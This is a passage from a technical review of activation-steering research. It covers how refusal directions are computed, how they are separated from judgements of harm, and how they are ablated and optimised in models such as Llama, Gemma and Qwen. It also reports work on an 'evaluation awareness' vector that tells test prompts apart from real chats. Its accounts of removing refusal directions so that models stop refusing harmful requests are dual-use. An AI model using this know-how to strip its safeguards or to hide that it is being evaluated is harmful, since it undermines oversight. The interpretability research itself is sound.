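The simplest remedy is to build the vector from matched pairs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. Each pair uses the same prompt in a shared template, with the behaviour expressed in one version and suppressed in the other. The researchers also screen the prompts by checking that steering a behaviour affects that behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as it affects any other.

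Defenders of these methods can reply that matched wording already deals with much of the problem. Braun notes that most steering methods learn from paired samples, so criticism of contrasts between two unrelated datasets applies less to them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, make this argument for their own vector. They built it from 16 pairs that matched in topic, style and length, and differed only in whether the prompt described a real user or an evaluation. In all six models they tested, the vector separated ordinary chats from prompts from an unseen benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Steering towards evaluation also made three of four models more likely to write that they were being tested.

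The steering result is hard to explain if the vector represents only the layout of benchmark questions. It is easier to explain if the vector promotes talk about evaluation, since the pairs contained words such as "evaluator". The classification result is weaker evidence because the chats and benchmark prompts differed in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. Matching the pairs limits which differences enter the vector, but the vector can still separate unmatched test prompts by some property that happens to correlate with the vector.

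Matched pairs are also harder to write when the model has to make a different decision for each prompt. The model might call a tool for "What is the weather in Paris now?" and directly answer "What is the weather in Paris usually like in June?" Most of the wording cancels, but "now" appears in only one prompt, so a researcher would need many pairs that signal the need for fresh information in different ways.

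Crossed designs make it possible to compute a separate vector for each format and average them:

r = ½ (r from commands only + r from questions only)

If the contributions are additive, the format term cancels within each vector, however many prompts each group contains. If the two vectors point in clearly different directions, the contributions aren't additive, or some other confound differs between the formats.

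A crossed design balances only the properties that the researcher thought of. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no property, so ten properties would require 1,024 groups of prompts. Some combinations are rare in practice, and writing prompts for them can introduce new confounds. In Devbunova's study, the model that rewrote user requests sometimes filled in the answers by mistake. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice prompts as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and about 95% afterwards.

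A researcher can also test the vector on a format that was absent from the contrast set. For example, they could build the vector from commands and questions, then remove it while the model reads requests written as error messages or table entries. If the tool calls stop there too, the difference between commands and questions is unlikely to explain the effect. If they continue, the vector may mostly represent format, or the model may use a different direction for the new format. Neither a crossed design nor a test on new formats can rule out confounds that accompany the decision in every format. Requests that need a tool may, for instance, mention dates or places more often however the user phrases them.

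## Separating the decision from the judgement behind it

A vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests could represent a judgement about the request ("this is harmful"), a decision about the reply ("I will decline") or a way to begin the reply ("I cannot"). These normally occur together, because a model that detects harm usually declines with a stock phrase. If the removal and addition tests measure only whether the model refuses, a vector for any of the three could pass both.

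Tool calls raise the same problem. A vector that triggers them could represent "this needs fresh information", "I will call a tool" or "write the marker that opens a tool call".

Arditi and colleagues did not settle what their refusal direction represents, but they noted that two earlier groups had argued that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for interventions that would distinguish the two.

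### Crossing harm with refusal

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when the chat template's post-instruction tokens are missing. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, so they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last post-instruction token. Both can carry information about the whole request, because neither position comes before its end.

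They sorted requests into four groups:

- harmful requests that the model refused
- harmful requests that it answered
- harmless requests that it refused
- harmless requests that it answered

The second and third groups are the informative ones, because the model's decision there does not match the type of request. Arditi and colleagues had filtered such prompts out of the data they used to choose their direction.

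Zhao and colleagues used refused harmful requests and answered harmless requests as two reference clusters. In Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, they measured which cluster was closer to the mismatched requests, meaning harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last instruction token, the mismatched requests lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, but at the last template token they lay closer to the cluster that had received the same decision.

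Each result has another possible explanation. In a blog post on the study, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers point out that the model might have misjudged the mismatched requests. If it represented a harmful request as harmless by the end of the template, the request's activations there would cluster with those of harmless requests even if they encoded only harm. The clusters at the last instruction token might instead reflect how the requests end, as the "harm" direction did in most of the small models that Chang and colleagues studied, because harmful requests from similar sources could have similar endings whether or not the model refused them.

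Zhao and colleagues therefore intervened next. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, as the mean over harmful requests minus the mean over harmless ones, and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. But adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate could not show what each direction represented.

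### The reply-inversion task

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues used a reply-inversion task, in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse would produce different replies. They showed the model a user's request, such as to make a cake, and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful would normally lead the model to refuse, but in this task it should lead the model to answer with an affirmative word.

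The table shows what each account of a vector predicts when a researcher adds it to a harmless request.

| What the vector represents | Ordinary request | Reply-inversion question |
|---|---|---|
| "This is harmful" | Refusal | "Certainly" |
| "I will decline" | Refusal | "No", or a refusal to answer the question |
| "Begin with a negative word" | Refusal | "No" |

All three accounts predict the same result for an ordinary request. On the reply-inversion question, the harmfulness vector changed "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal vector generally left "No" unchanged. Of the two, only the harmfulness vector therefore behaves as a judgement of harm would.

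### Judgements and answer words

The task might measure a preference for certain words rather than a judgement. In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether the "refusal rate" plotted for this task was the rate of "No" answers, and argued that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The reply confirmed that it was and suggested that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words that express refusal. It added that without the two fixed answers, the model might sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "no".

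This objection is serious for the refusal vector. The model already answers "No" about a cake, so a vector that promotes "No" would not change the answer. The unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the judgement stayed the same.

When Zhao and colleagues asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, the model answered "Certainly", but with the refusal vector added it answered "No". If "No" expressed a judgement, a vector that triggers refusals would be making a dangerous request seem safe. A push towards negative words is a simpler explanation, so this example makes the word account more plausible.

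The objection is much weaker for the harmfulness vector. A fixed word preference could explain its effects only by favouring "Certainly" in one setting and phrases like "I cannot" in another. Subtracting the vector also changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", as expected if the vector represents a judgement of harm. The vector could still represent something broader than harm, such as danger or controversy, since the task includes only one question.

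Swapping the answer words would give a sharper test. Suppose the model now has to answer "No" if a request could cause harm and "Certainly" if it could not. For a harmless request, the three possibilities predict different pairs of answers:

| Effect of the vector | Original wording | Swapped wording |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the request seem harmful | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Promotes the word "No" | "No" | "No" |
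| Changes neither the judgement nor the word | "No" | "Certainly" |

The same design works for tool calls. A researcher could ask the model whether a request needs fresh information while adding the tool-call vector, then repeat the test with the answer words swapped. If the vector made the model call a tool but didn't change its answer in either version, the vector would probably act after the model had assessed the request.

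### How judgement and refusal connect

Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different token positions, which could account for part of the low similarity between them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared directions at a single position, the token where the template ends and the model's reply begins. One direction separated requests the model refused from those it answered, and the other separated approving from disapproving moral judgements. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3 7B, 0.08 in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B.

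The low cosine similarities give no sign of a link between the two decisions, but they also don't show that the models actively keep them apart, which is Reblitz-Richardson's reading. Activations at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions often have fairly large cosine similarities there. In a simulation of unrelated directions for OLMo-3, 95% of the values fell below 0.41, so two unrelated directions might well produce a value of 0.10.

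The intervention is more informative. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero on the prompts tested, while its moral-judgement score barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75). In this model, the direction was necessary for refusing but not for making moral judgements. However, those judgements were about right and wrong in general, which is a broader question than whether a request could cause harm.

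During training, OLMo-3 also represented moral content well before it acquired most of its refusal direction. A probe could read moral content perfectly from the activations at every checkpoint tested, including early ones. The final refusal direction, however, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the model before chat training.

Refusal may still depend on judgement. To find out what it depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied activations within a moral subspace, a small set of directions that carry moral content, from one request in each pair into the run on the other. Copying more of these directions had a greater effect on OLMo-3's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at about the level that a single harm direction produced.

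Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on harm but not on the other moral content that shapes the model's judgements. Harm is only part of the explanation, because about three-quarters of the input that affected refusal lay outside the moral subspace. By contrast, the same kind of test suggested that refusal in Llama depends on broad moral content, while the result for Qwen was unclear.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) locates harm and refusal in different layers of a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to separate at layer 9, while the change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The cosine similarity between the harm direction and this change did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. Activations in many models get longer with depth, so the growth alone doesn't show that refusal happens late.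 But the low similarity suggests that harm affects refusal through later computation rather than by adding directly to the refusal signal.

If so, adding a harm vector should cause a refusal only when that later computation responds to it. When the vector was added at layer 10 in a single pass, its effect disappeared before the output, but Zhao and colleagues produced refusals with theirs. A vector's failure to trigger a refusal would therefore be weak evidence that it does not represent harm.

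### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, which may be because they lack a necessary ability, need more information, or have no body to do what the user describes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means vector for each of 11 categories, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete requests and requests for things the model cannot do.

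In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between vectors for different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Vectors from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. The vectors for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the vectors for incomplete requests or missing abilities.

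The values of 0.4 to 0.6 are hard to interpret on their own. Ten of the 11 categories drew their harmless prompts from one shared pool, so any peculiarity of that pool entered all ten vectors and made them more alike. Differences in topic between the categories made the vectors less alike.

Joad and colleagues then added each vector to three models on 200 test prompts, half of which called for a refusal. Without a vector, each model refused 50% of each half. Nearly every vector raised refusals on both halves together. With any of the vectors, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones.

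These figures alone would be weak evidence that the vectors work in the same way, because differences between vectors are hard to see when the model refuses almost everything. But Joad and colleagues also tried lower strengths and found broadly the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, although the vectors for incomplete requests and missing abilities reached saturation more slowly.

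Joad and colleagues report less uniform results for removal. Removing the safety category's direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported, or that treated the model as human. Some refusals therefore did not require the safety direction, even in the conditions tested.

Another result from the same experiments fits this account poorly. On prompts pooled from all categories, removing the safety direction stopped only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. These figures seem too low if safety refusals had nearly disappeared, so the range of 0.3 to 0.5 deserves some caution. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped far more refusals (87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively).

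A small example shows how addition can work with any of the vectors while removal works well only with the mixed one. Suppose an activation has three numbers: a shared refusal signal, one specific to harmful requests and one specific to unsupported requests. Harmless requests average (0, 0, 0), harmful ones (1, 1, 0) and unsupported ones (1, 0, 1). The two refusal vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, within the range Joad and colleagues found. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the first number is above 0.4.

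Adding either vector to a harmless request raises the first number to 1 and causes a refusal. Removal depends on which direction the researcher chooses:

| Direction removed | Harmful request becomes | Unsupported request becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0): answers | (0.5, −0.5, 1): refuses |
| Average of both, (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, −0.5): answers | (0, −0.5, 0.5): answers |

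The category-specific signal tilts the harmful direction away from the shared one, so removing the harmful direction deletes only half of the shared signal from an unsupported request. In an addition experiment, a researcher can compensate for the tilt by adding a larger multiple of the vector, but removal has no equivalent adjustment. Averaging over categories reduces the tilt.

Sparse autoencoders provide further evidence for a shared signal. These networks break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that recurred across refusal categories, along with many features specific to one or a few categories.

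### What a yes-or-no score hides

The category vectors had similar effects on whether the models refused, but different effects on the reasons they gave. Joad and colleagues added each vector while the models responded to 25 harmful prompts that the models refused even without it, and had another model classify the stated reasons. The table shows some of these results for Gemma alongside the refusal rates from the 200-prompt test.

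| Category used to build the vector | Refusals where called for | Refusals of harmless prompts | Most common reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| Treating the model as human | 100% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Unsupported requests | 98% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | Unclear request (76%) |

One test prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady. With the vector for incomplete requests, the model replied that it did not understand and needed more context. With the vector for requests that treat the model as human, it replied that an AI assistant is not capable of stealing. A yes-or-no score counts both replies as refusals, although neither gives the reason the model would normally give for refusing this request.

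The effect on reasons was less regular in the other two models. When Joad and colleagues added the vector for treating the model as human, safety was still the most common reason, given in 48% of Llama's replies and 64% of Qwen's.

Totals can also hide changes in opposite directions. In Qwen, adding the vector for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at 50% on prompts that called for refusal, but on the 25 prompts that Qwen normally refused, 60% of the replies were no longer refusals. The vector may have stopped some refusals while causing about as many others. The two figures come from different classifiers and partly different prompts, so scoring could explain some of the discrepancy.

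*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports a similar problem with removal. The researchers asked a model about itself, for example by requesting its system prompt. They removed 250 sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on such questions than on neutral ones. A classifier based on refusal phrases classed 100% of replies as refusals before the removal and 35% afterwards, which looks like a large change in the decision.

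Another model judged the replies, separating formal refusals from deflections, which avoid the question without openly declining. Formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of replies were neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, compliance rose by 0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero. Much of the apparent loss of refusal was therefore a shift from open refusal to deflection. The test covered only 10 to 20 prompts in one model and removed a set of features rather than a difference-in-means direction, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere.

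In a separate experiment, the researchers added the difference in means between harmful and neutral prompts when the model was given questions it already declined. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. The vector changed the stated justification with little effect on the decision, so measuring only refusals would have shown almost no effect.

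For tool calls, more detailed scoring would record which tool the model called, with what arguments, and whether a reply without a call answered the request, asked a question or declined. If scoring recorded only whether the model called a tool, a vector that turns direct answers into requests for clarification would look the same as one that has no effect.

### When the vector carries the answer label

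A direction can also represent the label a test uses for an outcome, rather than the concept behind it. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied this with a logic task in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. The model reads a statement such as "Alice is married to Bob" and decides whether a second statement follows from it or contradicts it. Llama-3.2 1B answered "entailment" to nearly everything, so it was almost always right when the second statement followed but missed all 4,957 contradictions.

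To fix this, Yuan and Vlachos computed the difference in mean activations between items the model got right and items it got wrong, at layer 13 of 16. All the errors were on contradictions, so the contrast between right and wrong items was almost the same as the contrast between the two answer labels. The vector was meant to represent better reasoning, but it almost certainly represented the answer label too.

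When they added the vector only to the kinds of item that the model got wrong, accuracy on those items rose from zero to 100%. The correct answer to all of them was "contradiction", so a vector that forced this answer regardless of the statements would also reach 100%, and the result doesn't show that the vector repaired the model's judgement.

Yuan and Vlachos therefore propose a check called cross-rule transfer. They add the vector while the model works on problems that have the same answer labels but use logical rules it already handles correctly. Accuracy should stay high if the vector improves reasoning, but if it forces a label, the model should start giving that label when it is wrong. On 500 items where the right answer was "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

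The position of the edit supported the same conclusion. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only at the label restored all the missed contradictions, while adding it only during the reasoning restored none. Arditi and colleagues' selection rule would also have excluded the chosen layer as too late.

Some details of the study are hard to reconcile. As defined, the vector should point from contradiction towards entailment, yet adding it produced contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos also write that no strength restored the missed contradictions without harming the other items, but their table lists 100% accuracy at three lower strengths when the vector was added to every item.

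A label bias could still produce perfect accuracy at a lower strength. Suppose the model's log-odds of answering "contradiction" are −1 for contradictions and −5 for entailments, so it answers "entailment" to both. If the vector adds 2 to the log-odds for every item, they become +1 and −3, and all the answers are correct. The model already distinguished the two kinds of item, and the vector only moved the threshold for answering "contradiction". Adding 6 would give +5 and +1, and the model would answer "contradiction" to every item.

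Cross-rule transfer and the addition test can lead to opposite readings of the same result. If adding a vector makes a model call a search tool for "What is the capital of France?", the result is a success in the addition test because the vector was sufficient for a call. But a researcher who believes the vector represents the need for fresh information also has reason to check whether the model now treats the request as needing a search. If the model still says that no search is needed under both wordings of a reply-inversion question, the vector probably promotes the call itself.

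## Other directions that change the same decision

Suppose a vector passes both tests, so removing it stops tool calls and adding it causes them. This means the vector works, but other vectors might work too, and testing only one doesn't show whether they do.

In the running example, several directions can easily pass a causal test. Tool-call requests average (3, 2) and direct-answer requests average (1, 1). Suppose later layers use only the first number, and the model calls a tool when that number is above 2.

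| Direction | First number after adding it to (1, 1) | First number after removing it from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the difference in means | 3 | −0.2 |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 1.15 |
| (3, −2) | 4 | 1.85 |

All three directions pass, because every addition ends above 2 and every removal ends below it. The last two are perpendicular, and any mixture of them with positive weights also passes if the researcher adds enough of it. Many different directions therefore pass, even though the model decides by comparing one number with one threshold.

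### Regions of working directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps so that adding more of it would make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the replies to harmless ones.

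They then searched for cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and report that these had the desired effects both when removed and when added. However, the weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew, and this decline was faster in smaller models.

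Luo and colleagues found that a vector 73 degrees away from the real one kept most of the effect, but their vector still had a component along the real one. These results go further because they involve perpendicular vectors, which have no such component.

Directions that pass the same two tests can have different side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowers TruthfulQA scores, as it did in the refusal study. In Gemma 2 9B, removing that direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing an optimised one lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced the drop by 40% on average. Part of the drop therefore comes from the particular vector removed, not from the loss of refusal.

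A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because in the example above a single threshold on a single number produces a two-dimensional cone. To show that two directions contribute separately, a researcher has to find out how they affect each other.

### Right angles and independence

Removing one direction leaves the component along a perpendicular direction unchanged, but only at the layer where the removal takes place. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving (3, 3.5). If a researcher first removes the direction (1, 0), the activation becomes (0, 2), and the next layer doesn't change it. The component along the perpendicular direction (0, 1) is then 2 instead of 3.5.

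Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means, then removed each direction in turn while the model read 128 harmful requests. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions *a* and *b* are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

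cos(x, a) = cos(x with b removed, a)

cos(x, b) = cos(x with a removed, b)

Here x is the activation at that layer, and the removal also applies at all earlier layers. The condition covers indirect effects, because any influence that passes through a nonlinear layer would change one of the cosine similarities at a later layer.

The researchers added a penalty for such changes to the optimisation and found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each affected refusal much more than random vectors did, although the directions found later had smaller effects. When the researchers removed these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, refusals fell further with each additional direction removed, and removing four or more reduced refusals more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means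 directions from different layers did not have this benefit, so removing more directions was not enough by itself.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but the additive effect is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In the example, removing (2, 3) from (3, 2) lowers the first number by 1.85, and removing (3, −2) lowers it by 1.15. Removing both lowers it by 3, exactly the sum, even though there is only one threshold. Additive effects suggest that the directions carry different parts of the input to a decision, but those parts could feed one mechanism or several.

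The search was also biased towards similar results, because the researchers optimised every direction to reproduce the same target replies. They had generated the replies for removal and addition by intervening with the difference-in-means vector. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

Joad and colleagues computed category-specific refusal vectors from ordinary averages. Their results also show that more than one vector can cause refusal, so this conclusion does not depend on optimisation.

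### Vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that behaviour cannot single out one vector. For a small enough vector v, the change in the model's output is roughly proportional to v:

output(x + v) ≈ output(x) + Jv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. Suppose there is another vector v₀ that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

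J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. The same is true with any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have this effect.

In the running example, the output depends only on the first number, so v₀ can be (0, −6). Adding it to the difference in means, (2, 1), gives (2, −5). The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −5) are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.08, but adding either one to (1, 1) raises the first number to 3.

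The argument is about adding a vector. Removing (2, −5) from (3, 2) instead leaves the first number at 3.28, so the tool call still happens. The removal test therefore rules out some vectors that the addition test cannot distinguish from r, so it is worth running both. Even together, the two tests leave more than one candidate, as the first table showed.

The proof is also limited by its linear approximation, whose error grows with the square of the steering strength. J varies from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must have no effect on any prompt. Such a v₀ is not guaranteed to exist, since J has far more rows (about 50,000 output tokens) than columns (a few thousand activation numbers).

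Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that models ignore most directions in practice. Across 200 prompts, the activations they measured varied along only about 60 dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5 3B. But a model's output may respond strongly to changes along a direction in which its activations rarely vary, and they acknowledge that they did not check this. The sample was also small. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal variation along at most 199 dimensions.

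In their main test of the prediction, they computed a difference-in-means vector v for each of five traits, including formality, politeness and sentiment. They added either v alone or v plus a random perpendicular vector, and used classifiers to score the replies to 100 test prompts. Averaged over ten random vectors, scores in the two conditions differed by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the trait and model. Differences below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. A larger test with 50 random vectors gave average differences of 0.08 to 0.29. A test with different kinds of prompts gave some differences of about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

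They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

Two vectors can also have similar effects because neither has much effect. The gap between the two vectors should therefore be compared with the gap between steering and no steering, and a difference of 0.19 standard deviations doesn't give this ratio. Adding −v would be a useful check. If it produced nearly the same scores as v, the steering would be too weak to distinguish any two vectors.

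The random perpendicular vectors in the main experiment also had length 1. If v was much longer than that, the addition barely changed it.

A separate measurement of the models' raw next-token scores used perpendicular vectors as long as v. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector on top of v moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as v alone had. In Llama, it moved them 54% to 84% as far. These vectors clearly did not satisfy Jv₀ = 0. They changed the output considerably, but perhaps in ways that a classifier for formality or politeness does not measure.

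The experiments therefore illustrate a practical problem rather than confirm the theorem. A score for one behaviour cannot distinguish v from v plus another vector that affects other behaviours.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, one that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output.

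| Unit | Value for input x | Weight in the output | Normal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 | Varies with the input, but the output ignores it |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | Could affect the output, but never varies |
| h₃ | x | 1 | Carries the input to the output |

Their intervention is an interchange, which replaces the component along a direction with its value from a run on another input. Take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two hidden units. For an input of 1, the hidden activation is (1, 0, 1). Copying the component from a run with an input of 5 adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, or 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

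The interchange leaves h₃, the unit that normally carries the input, at 1, so it has not found where the network stores its input, although it appears to have. The direction carries information about the input through h₁, which does not affect the output, and changes the output through h₂, which is always zero in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go somewhere together and John then gives something to the other person, the right name is "Mary". They optimised a direction in one MLP so that an interchange along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The interchange reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas copying the MLP's entire activation raised it by 8%. When they deleted the part of the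 direction that has no effect on the rest of the model, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem. At least three-quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP have no effect on its output, so many disconnected directions are possible there. A direction they optimised in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same deletion (127.5%, down from 140.7%).

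### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these effects reflect how a network actually spreads information over many units.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the deletion test can reject good explanations. When they applied it to h₃ in the three-unit network, only 20% of the effect remained, so h₃ would count as an illusion too. They left the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, and by the same method the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 instead preserves the full effect of both directions. Either way, the test fails to separate the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right about its weakness here.

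Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in their small network are somewhat artificial, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of h₃. They argue that this objection doesn't apply to the cases in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

Wu and colleagues are less convincing about GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. But the direction reduced the model's preference by nearly half, and a component can contribute substantially to a decision without reversing it alone. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had optimised and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the result shows little more than that optimisation can make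 a model return a chosen answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, replace the question of what to call these effects with a measurement. They compare an interchange along one direction with copying the entire activation from the other run. Copying everything involves no training, so its effect comes from the model alone. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let w record how the output responds to each number. For a direction d of length 1,

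effect of the interchange ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

effect of copying everything ≈ w·Δ

In this approximation, the effects of interchanges along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the combined effect of the others is negative.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying everything has an effect of 1, and so does an interchange along Δ. But an interchange along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21. This interchange changes the second coordinate by 0.35, although that coordinate is the same in both runs. If w is (0, 1) instead, there is a dormant pathway. Copying everything then has no effect, but an interchange along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

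Optimising for a larger effect tends to find such in-between directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to make the output match the other run's output, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. At 16,489 of them, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than copying everything. At 4,300, it changed the output even though copying everything had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of copying everything, most of the excess disappeared.

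### Averaged and optimised directions

Dormant pathways are less of a concern for the difference in means. In the three-unit network, the average activations for any two groups of inputs differ by a multiple of (1, 0, 1), which has a zero component along the dormant unit. More generally, activations hardly vary with the input along a dormant direction, so the two groups' averages are almost equal along it. An optimised vector can use any direction that changes the output, including a dormant one.

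Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements support this distinction. Summed over the sites they compared, interchanges along the difference in means had 0.88 times the effect of copying everything, while interchanges along the direction halfway between the difference in means and the average w had 2.11 times that effect. The halfway direction required no training, so the excess over copying everything depends on the direction used, not on training itself.

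The distinction is not absolute. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested interchanges in models without chat training, and they warn that their numbers do not apply to steering or ablation. Adding a large multiple of r can still push an activation outside its normal range. Arditi and colleagues chose their vector from many candidates by its effects, which is a mild form of optimisation, though every candidate was a difference between averages.

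The optimised cones show how many ways there are to change the decision, but they are weaker evidence about how many of these the model uses. Wollschläger and colleagues selected the directions for their effect on the output, so some may work through mechanisms that play little part in ordinary refusals.

### Tests that limit the number of dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which experiments can show how many dimensions a signal occupies. They study how models represent whether an answer is correct, using pairs of right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA.

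In the first experiment, steering Qwen2 7B along a linear probe's direction lowered its error rate from 61% to 52% as the strength rose from −5 to +5. Steering along random vectors changed the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, and steering along vectors perpendicular to the probe's direction changed it by 0.3. This shows that the probe's direction affects the answers, but the model could also use ten other directions.

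After the probe's direction was erased, a classifier could no longer use the activations to distinguish right from wrong answers better than chance in any of the five models tested. This doesn't limit the number of dimensions the model uses either, because with only two groups, erasing one direction can defeat every linear classifier even if the model uses eight dimensions. The experiment also didn't measure the model's answers, so it doesn't show that the model needs the direction.

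Only the third experiment varied the number of dimensions. Cho and colleagues trained subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions so that the prediction would flip when they swapped the components within a subspace between a right and a wrong answer. The table lists the size that worked best in each model. Scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Best number of dimensions | Score at that size | Score with 32 dimensions |
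|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect at the layers they tested. Their search addresses the right question, but "at most five" may be too strong. Scores differ little between subspace sizes, and larger subspaces may score worse because they have more parameters to fit to the same data.

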